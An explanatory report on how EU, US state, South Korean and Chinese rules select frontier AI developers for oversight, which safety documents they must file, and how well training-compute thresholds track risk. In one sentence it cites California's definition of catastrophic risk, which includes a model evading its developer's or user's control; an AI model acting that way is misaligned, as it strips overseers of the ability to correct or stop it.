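# How regulators select AI developers for scrutiny, and how expected oversight shapes what developers disclose about safety

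## Who oversees AI developers and what developers publish about safety

Public bodies oversee artificial intelligence (AI) developers by checking how they build, test and release AI models. Much of the recent law concerns frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Before August 2025, these companies largely decided what to tell the public about the safety of their models. Since then, the European Union and California have made some safety documents compulsory. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a comparison of the four regimes by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

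No regulator has the staff to study every developer closely. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the EU unit that supervises the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation to raise its supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. Lawmakers and agencies therefore use criteria to decide which developers to cover and which to question. The usual criteria are training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), the model's capability, the company's revenue, the number of users, and whether anyone can download the model. Developers can also read these criteria and adjust what they publish before any official contacts them.

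### Coverage and examination

A rule covers every AI developer that meets its written criteria, but regulators choose which developers to examine. They may examine a developer by sending questions, testing a model or opening an investigation. A developer can be covered by a rule for years without being examined.

The EU's AI Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's label for the large-scale risks of the most capable models, have extra duties. The main test is how much compute was used to train the model, so most companies can work out for themselves whether the extra duties apply.

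The European Commission has much more discretion in examining developers under the same Act. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's first choice, and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026.

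A developer's decision whether to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice affects how much scrutiny it can expect. The Code lists steps that a developer can take to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. Meta declined to sign. According to Commission guidelines quoted in Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), companies that stay outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the regulator will know less about how they comply. Meta therefore has more reason to expect questions than OpenAI does, although the Act places the same duties on both.

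Expected oversight is the scrutiny or penalty that a developer thinks likely but has not yet faced. A developer expects little oversight if it falls outside a rule's criteria, or if it falls inside them but thinks nobody will examine it.

### The overseers

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems.

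Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports from developers and the public.

New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to California's SB 53. The office can also write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's Attorney General can enforce some of the duties. Illinois goes further than either state by requiring every large frontier developer there to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028, according to METR. The auditor must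 check whether the developer followed its own procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and can act against deceptive business practices in almost any industry, which can include false claims about safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, lists CAISI agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tests models with their developers' cooperation.

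Data protection authorities enforce privacy law and can question a developer about the personal data in its training material or its chatbot's records. The EU has 27 such national authorities. Christoph notes that critics have faulted some of them for having too few resources and acting inconsistently.

These bodies differ greatly in what they can make companies do. The AI Office, the FTC and data protection authorities can demand answers, and a state attorney general can take a company to court. CAISI and the UK institute depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, so a test by either is weak evidence that a regulator singled a company out.

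### The documents

A safety framework describes how a developer will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Several companies published one before any law required it. SB 53 now requires "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above a set threshold, to publish a framework that covers ten topics. These include the capability levels at which a model could become catastrophically dangerous, the safeguards the developer will apply in response, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

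A system card is a report that describes a particular model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" with each new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer may put the required contents in a system card, though the law does not require one by name. Smaller frontier developers must provide basic information: a release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. System cards often contain much more than this, which developers disclose voluntarily.

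The EU's Code of Practice sends more of the same material to the regulator. According to the text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory gives the AI Office a full model report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. The signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

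Developers send incident reports to authorities after harm or a serious failure. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Code treats any such theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days.

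The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a training-data summary, which describes the content used to train the model. This includes providers of open-source models, whom the Act excuses from some other paperwork. The summary serves copyright holders more than safety researchers, but anyone can see whether a company has published it, so a regulator can spot a missing one without inside information.

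Other filings are not made public. Large frontier developers send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They submit it through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute criterion for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. They must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office. The Commission receives these documents through its secure platform, EU SEND.

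| Document | California, SB 53 | European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; compulsory for large frontier developers | Code signatories give it to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| System card or model report | Public; the law sets minimum contents | Code signatories give the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
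| Incident report | Compulsory; confidential | The Act requires reports to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities; the Code sets deadlines |
| Training-data summary | Not part of SB 53 | Public; compulsory for all general-purpose models |
| Other filings | Summaries of risk from internal use; confidential | Notices of systemic-risk models, and technical documentation on request; confidential |

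Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that has not signed must still show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

### What expected oversight can change

A developer that expects scrutiny can change how much it publishes. This effect is the easiest to measure because outsiders can count documents, topics or test results, but a longer document may still contain little useful information.

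A statement such as "We test our models for dangerous capabilities" commits a company to almost nothing. Outsiders have something to check if the company names the test, when it will run the test, and the score that triggers a safeguard. SB 53 may discourage such specific commitments, because a large frontier developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, and a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one.

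Accuracy is whether published statements are true. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers all frontier developers, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones. Readers can seldom judge accuracy from a document alone and usually need a second source, such as an independent test, a leaked record or a later correction.

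Expected oversight can also affect whether developers disclose information to the public or only to the regulator. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Developers may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. A company could therefore tell officials more while publishing less, and a researcher who looked only at its website would conclude that it was disclosing less.

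### Dates for before-and-after comparison

Researchers test whether oversight changed disclosure by comparing what companies published before and after a rule or a promise. This comparison can mislead because companies can prepare for a law long before it binds them. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months before it took effect, and the EU adopted the AI Act more than a year before its duties for general-purpose models began. The EU duties and California's law also took effect only five months apart, and many of the same companies fall under both. A company that changed its safety framework in late 2025 could have been responding to either law or acting for unrelated reasons.

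The EU timetable offers a useful contrast between the start of duties and the start of enforcement, because the duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models before release and report publicly on capabilities and limitations.
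- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the government to require reports from developers of the largest models on their training and safety tests. The reports went to the government, not the public.
- **21 May 2024:** AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish safety frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories.
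- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revoked the 2023 order. Three days later came Executive Order 14179, which, as the law firm Alston & Bird summarizes it, directs agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI.
- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 took effect in California, and large frontier developers came under a legal duty to publish a safety framework and follow it.
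- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, including through fines.

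## What the laws say about which developers are covered

In the EU, a developer normally has extra safety duties if it trains a general-purpose AI model with more than a set amount of compute, even if the developer is a small start-up. California also uses a compute threshold, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature says it wants the law to follow the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. The revenue threshold therefore reflects a judgment about which companies should carry the burden, and the legislature did not claim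 that companies with less revenue build safer models.

### Compute thresholds in the EU

For a typical language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP. Training one with 100 billion parameters on the same data takes about 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much. These two amounts are the EU's thresholds.

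The lower threshold helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. According to the Commission's summary of the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. However, a model above the threshold may be too narrow to count if it can only transcribe speech, and one below it may count if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

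The higher threshold is in the AI Act itself. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is capability, and compute is a proxy for it, so a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A developer whose model has these capabilities despite using less compute must also notify the Commission.

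Whether a developer near the threshold is covered can depend on which compute counts toward the total. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, the total includes compute used to improve the model before its release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. A company that uses a lot of compute to generate training text for one model with another could therefore report a higher total under the Act than under SB 53.

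Besides keeping technical documentation and publishing a training-data summary, developers of all general-purpose models in the EU must give information to companies that build on the model and adopt a copyright policy. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The copy of the amended Act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* lists four further duties for models with systemic risk:

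- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Companies that adapt somebody else's model usually don't have these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if its changes use more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, the changes would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Very few companies would come close to that threshold. Those that exceed it need to document only what they changed and the new data they used.

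The EU rules apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, which it can do through an online interface, a download or a product that contains the model. Using a model only inside the company can also count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

### Notification and rebuttal

Developers must reserve chips and plan a budget before training a large model, so the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission often starts before training ends. *Article 52*, the European Commission's online copy of the procedure, requires the notification to include the information that shows the model meets the capability condition.

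A developer may attach arguments that its model is an exception. It can argue, for example, that its model was trained with a lot of compute but still falls well short of the most advanced models. The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments. The Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated".

Developers have a reason to comply while they wait for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the developer, but if it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A developer that put off safety testing in the hope of a favourable decision could therefore have been in breach while it waited.

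The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk if its developer failed to report it. It must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would let outsiders see which models the rules cover without estimating the compute themselves.

### Calls to change the 10^25 threshold

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 51*. The EU had just amended the Act substantively for the first time, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. That regulation postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

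A year earlier, France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a full new law. It preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules.

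*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold by April 2026. Tens of models were then expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no date for doing so and no test for when an amendment is necessary.

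The delay steadily widens the group of covered developers. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, so the capability needed to qualify rises each time a better model appears, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. More developers will therefore cross the threshold with models well behind the frontier, and each will have to accept the extra duties or argue for an exception.

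### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Either way, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision:

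- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens;
- the training compute, either in FLOP or estimated from the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type;
- results from benchmarks and other evaluations, including the range of tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
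- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to have a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria describe the resources that went into the model. The types of input and output and the evaluation results concern what the model can do, and the last two criteria concern how many people and businesses it could affect. The Act does not weight the criteria, and only the one for business users includes a number. A model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but this alone does not mean it has systemic risk. Because there is no threshold for end users, the developer of a popular chatbot cannot calculate when the Commission would act.

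Some criteria may carry more weight for AI agents, which can take actions such as browsing websites or running code. In guidance on agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied reach separately in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a report for the Commission's in-house science service.

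The Commission can specify and update the criteria for designation. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that gave this work lower priority for 2026. Developers whose models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP therefore have little guidance on how likely they are to be designated.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that arose after the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. These requests also go through EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

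User numbers also help decide which authority supervises an AI system in the EU. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. EU law defines these services mainly by their number of users, with a threshold of 45 million a month. Being built into such a service does not make the underlying model one with systemic risk.

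### California's two tiers

SB 53 covers a company as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the formula above, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach that level with about 34 trillion tokens of training data. The total includes operations used in later work on the model, so a developer that used 8×10^25 operations for the first training run and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning would be covered, with a total of 1.1×10^26.

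The law covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, even if the model isn't finished. On the most natural reading, it leaves out a company that downloads a frontier model and does a small amount of fine-tuning, because another developer used almost all the compute. The definition doesn't depend on where the developer or its customers are, although a California court would still need jurisdiction over a foreign company.

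A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. This includes revenue from any line of business, and revenue from affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A small frontier developer owned by a retailer with revenue above the threshold would therefore count as large. An independent developer that had raised several billion dollars from investors would not count if its revenue were below the threshold.

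All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also let employees who work on critical safety risks report serious dangers or breaches of the law without retaliation.

Only large frontier developers must provide the safety framework, the summaries of risk assessments and the filings on internal use. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework. They must also run an anonymous internal channel for employees to raise concerns, and give monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

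A smaller frontier developer does not face the state's civil penalties, but an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue it, and a court can make it pay the employee's legal fees. The employee protections cover catastrophic risks from any of the company's foundation models, not just its frontier models. "Foundation models" is the law's term for broadly trained models that can adapt to many tasks.

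The duties concern a narrow class of dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Harm from a chatbot's poor medical advice would fall outside this definition, however many users received it.

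SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it. California's Office of Emergency Services may also let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own.

California has no process for designating a company below the thresholds or excusing one above them. Each developer works out its own status, and a disagreement would reach a court only if the Attorney General sued. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The legislature told it to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can often verify revenue, at least for listed companies, but they usually have to estimate training compute.

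### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, only after she and legislators agreed on changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

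The amendment changed which large developers bear New York's heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the first version defined large developers by computing, while the final one uses the same $500 million revenue test as California. A start-up that trains an expensive model before it has many customers could have met the earlier definition but will not meet the new one.

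The laws otherwise differ mostly in enforcement. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's new office can also write rules, so developers may receive more detailed instructions there without a new statute. Smaller frontier developers are also exempt from Illinois's yearly outside audit.

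### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The EU eases some obligations for developers of such models, but only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely and the developer publishes the parameters together with information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission adds that the developer must not charge for access. A company that publishes its parameters but forbids certain commercial uses could therefore fail to qualify.

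The exemption frees the developer from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. Open release does not replace either of these, because parameters reveal very little about whose books or websites went into the training data.

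Models with systemic risk lose the exemption entirely. The AI Act's recital 104 says that openness is not enough to excuse their developers from the rules. Publishing a model helps other people inspect it, but does not oblige anyone to test it for dangerous capabilities or reduce the risks. Recital 112 says that early notification is especially important for open models, because once a model is released, its developer may find it harder to take the measures that the Act requires. The developer cannot delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

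SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the parameters. An open-weight developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations therefore has the same duties in California as a closed developer with the same revenue. New York's law is closely based on California's, so it probably treats open-weight developers the same way.

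### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses compute as one of several criteria for coverage. Its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for safety duties, which include assessing and reducing risks throughout the system's life. The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, defined by its use in areas such as health care, energy and hiring. Foreign companies must appoint a local representative if they meet any of several size thresholds, including annual revenue of 1 trillion won or an average of one million daily users in South Korea.

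China selects services by their possible influence on the public. Article 17 of its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures have no compute or revenue threshold and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

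A small company with a public chatbot may therefore have to file in China even if no compute-based rule covers it. A laboratory that trains a very large model for internal use would fall under compute-based rules without having to file in China. Chinese officials also have more room for judgment, because "social mobilization capacity" has no numerical threshold that a company can check in advance.

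### Federal agreements and bills in the United States

The White House has selected companies by agreement. Six companies are part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

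Selecting developers by agreement can produce a different list than any threshold would. Nvidia is best known for making the chips other companies use for training. Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU's Code of Practice but are not among the six. Companies that never signed the Accord have no commitments under it, however large their models.

Congress is considering three bills that would replace voluntary selection with statutory powers. All three would create a frontier AI regulator in the Department of Commerce, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). None had become law by early December 2026.

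The three federal bills would involve regulators at different stages. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the duty depends on both release and capability. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models that the public may never use. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer not covered by a federal law could still be covered in California.

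### How three developers would fare

The table compares the main criteria and the ways in which a developer can dispute them.

| Jurisdiction and status | Criterion | Number | Who decides | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Compute and type of output | More than 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Developer, then the Commission | Show that the model is too narrow |
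| EU: presumed systemic risk | Compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developer notifies; Commission rules on objections | Send arguments with the notification |
| EU: designated systemic risk | Annex XIII criteria | No overall number | Commission | Ask for reassessment after six months |
| California: frontier developer | Compute, including later modifications | More than 10^26 operations | Developer | No special procedure |
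| California: large frontier developer | Compute and group revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million | Developer; a court if the Attorney General sues | Defend the case in court |
| New York: large frontier developer, from 2027 | Frontier model and revenue | Revenue above $500 million | Developer, then state enforcers | Defend an enforcement case |
| South Korea: safety duties | Compute | 10^26 FLOP | Developer, then the science ministry | General administrative law |
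| China: filing duty | Influence on public opinion | None | Cyberspace Administration of China | General administrative law |

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a closed model with 5×10^26 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU. The model's training compute is 50 times the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic risk. It could argue for an exception, but would struggle to show that a leading model falls short of the most advanced ones. In California, the company is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework, and both jurisdictions can fine it if it doesn't comply.

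A start-up trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP. It has raised $3 billion, but its revenue last year was only $40 million. Under the EU rules it has the same classification as the large company, because the compute test doesn't depend on revenue or age. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2027, the heavier duties will begin in 2028. They would apply at once if a company with enough revenue took control of it.

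An open-weight developer trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and publishes it under a free licence. In the EU, the model's training compute is three times the threshold, so the developer loses the open-source exemption and must meet the same extra duties as the other two. Of the three developers, it has the best case for a rebuttal, since it may be able to show that newer models are far more capable. If the Commission agrees, the developer regains the exemption, and its main remaining duties are the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

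SB 53 places no duties on the open-weight developer if this is its largest model, even if the company earns billions of dollars. The company would become a frontier developer only if it used more than 7×10^25 further operations on the model. The EU presumes that all three models carry systemic risk, while California's law covers one company in its upper tier and one in its lower tier, and does not cover the third.

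## How well compute, capability, market size and openness identify risky developers

Legislators would like to select developers by how dangerous their models are, but nobody can measure that directly before something goes wrong, so they rely on proxies. A proxy is more useful if it rises with risk, if developers can measure it before release, while there is still time to take precautions, if outsiders can check the figure, and if developers can't get under the threshold without making their models safer.

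*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, treats timing, ease of measurement and outside checks as practical limits on any threshold. It warns that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them, and cites an earlier AI rule in New York as an example. Judged by the four questions, compute is the best way to choose which developers to look at first, but a much weaker guide to what they should then have to do.

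### Calculating training compute

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) and estimate it as 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards from the error to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

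6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, puts the model's training compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count in the formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model:

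6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total. Using that number in the formula for training compute would give about 6×10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Model | Training compute | EU general-purpose indicator, 10^23 | EU systemic risk, 10^25 | California frontier model, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
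| 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3×10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6×10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| xAI's Grok-3, as Epoch AI estimates it | 4.6×10^26 | Above | Above | Above |

A second method estimates training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9×10^20 operations. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of these chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, they would have performed roughly 6.4×10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1×10^25, about a third of that, which is plausible because chips in a large cluster are idle much of the time until data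 arrives or other chips finish.

A major advantage of using compute is early notice. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so they can usually work out months before release whether a model will cross a threshold.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers including Huawei, ByteDance, Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI also identified 22 models that are probably below the threshold but could be above it.

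The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the total is now higher. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives an average of about two new models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024. Even if that pace had not increased, there would be around 70 such models by December 2026.

The largest known training run is now xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Some commentary still holds that no model exceeds 10^26 FLOP. That was a fair reading of the public evidence when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* in December 2024, but it stopped being true when xAI released Grok-3 two months later.

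The evidence that developers have crossed 10^26 is clear for xAI but only suggestive for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5×10^26, but it labels the figure speculative and thinks the true number could be as low as 5×10^25. Its table puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest more than 10^26.

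The number of models above compute thresholds will probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its estimates for 2027 range from 10 in the slow scenario to 80 in the fast one. The projection extrapolates from past trends in investment, chip efficiency and the number of models developers release each year.

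Chips have other uses, which is one reason to expect the lower end. Transformer quotes an Epoch AI researcher who estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time and needed many of them to answer users' requests and run experiments. A company can therefore own enough chips to pass a threshold several times over and still choose a smaller training run.

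When a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, anyone can calculate the model's compute with the formula. When it doesn't, Epoch AI often estimates compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It tested this method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5×10^25 when the true figure was 7.9×10^24, which put the model above a threshold it had not reached.

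An error of that size matters a lot for Mistral Large, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1×10^25, just above the EU threshold, but hardly matters for Grok-3, which is 46 times over it. For several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gives no number and infers only that they are probably above 10^25. A developer near a threshold can make itself much harder to classify by not publishing its token count.

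Regulators could get better evidence of compute use than the public has. Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. This works less well for developers that own their data centres.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are linked through a series of loose correlations. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks because criminals can do more with them and more people depend on them.

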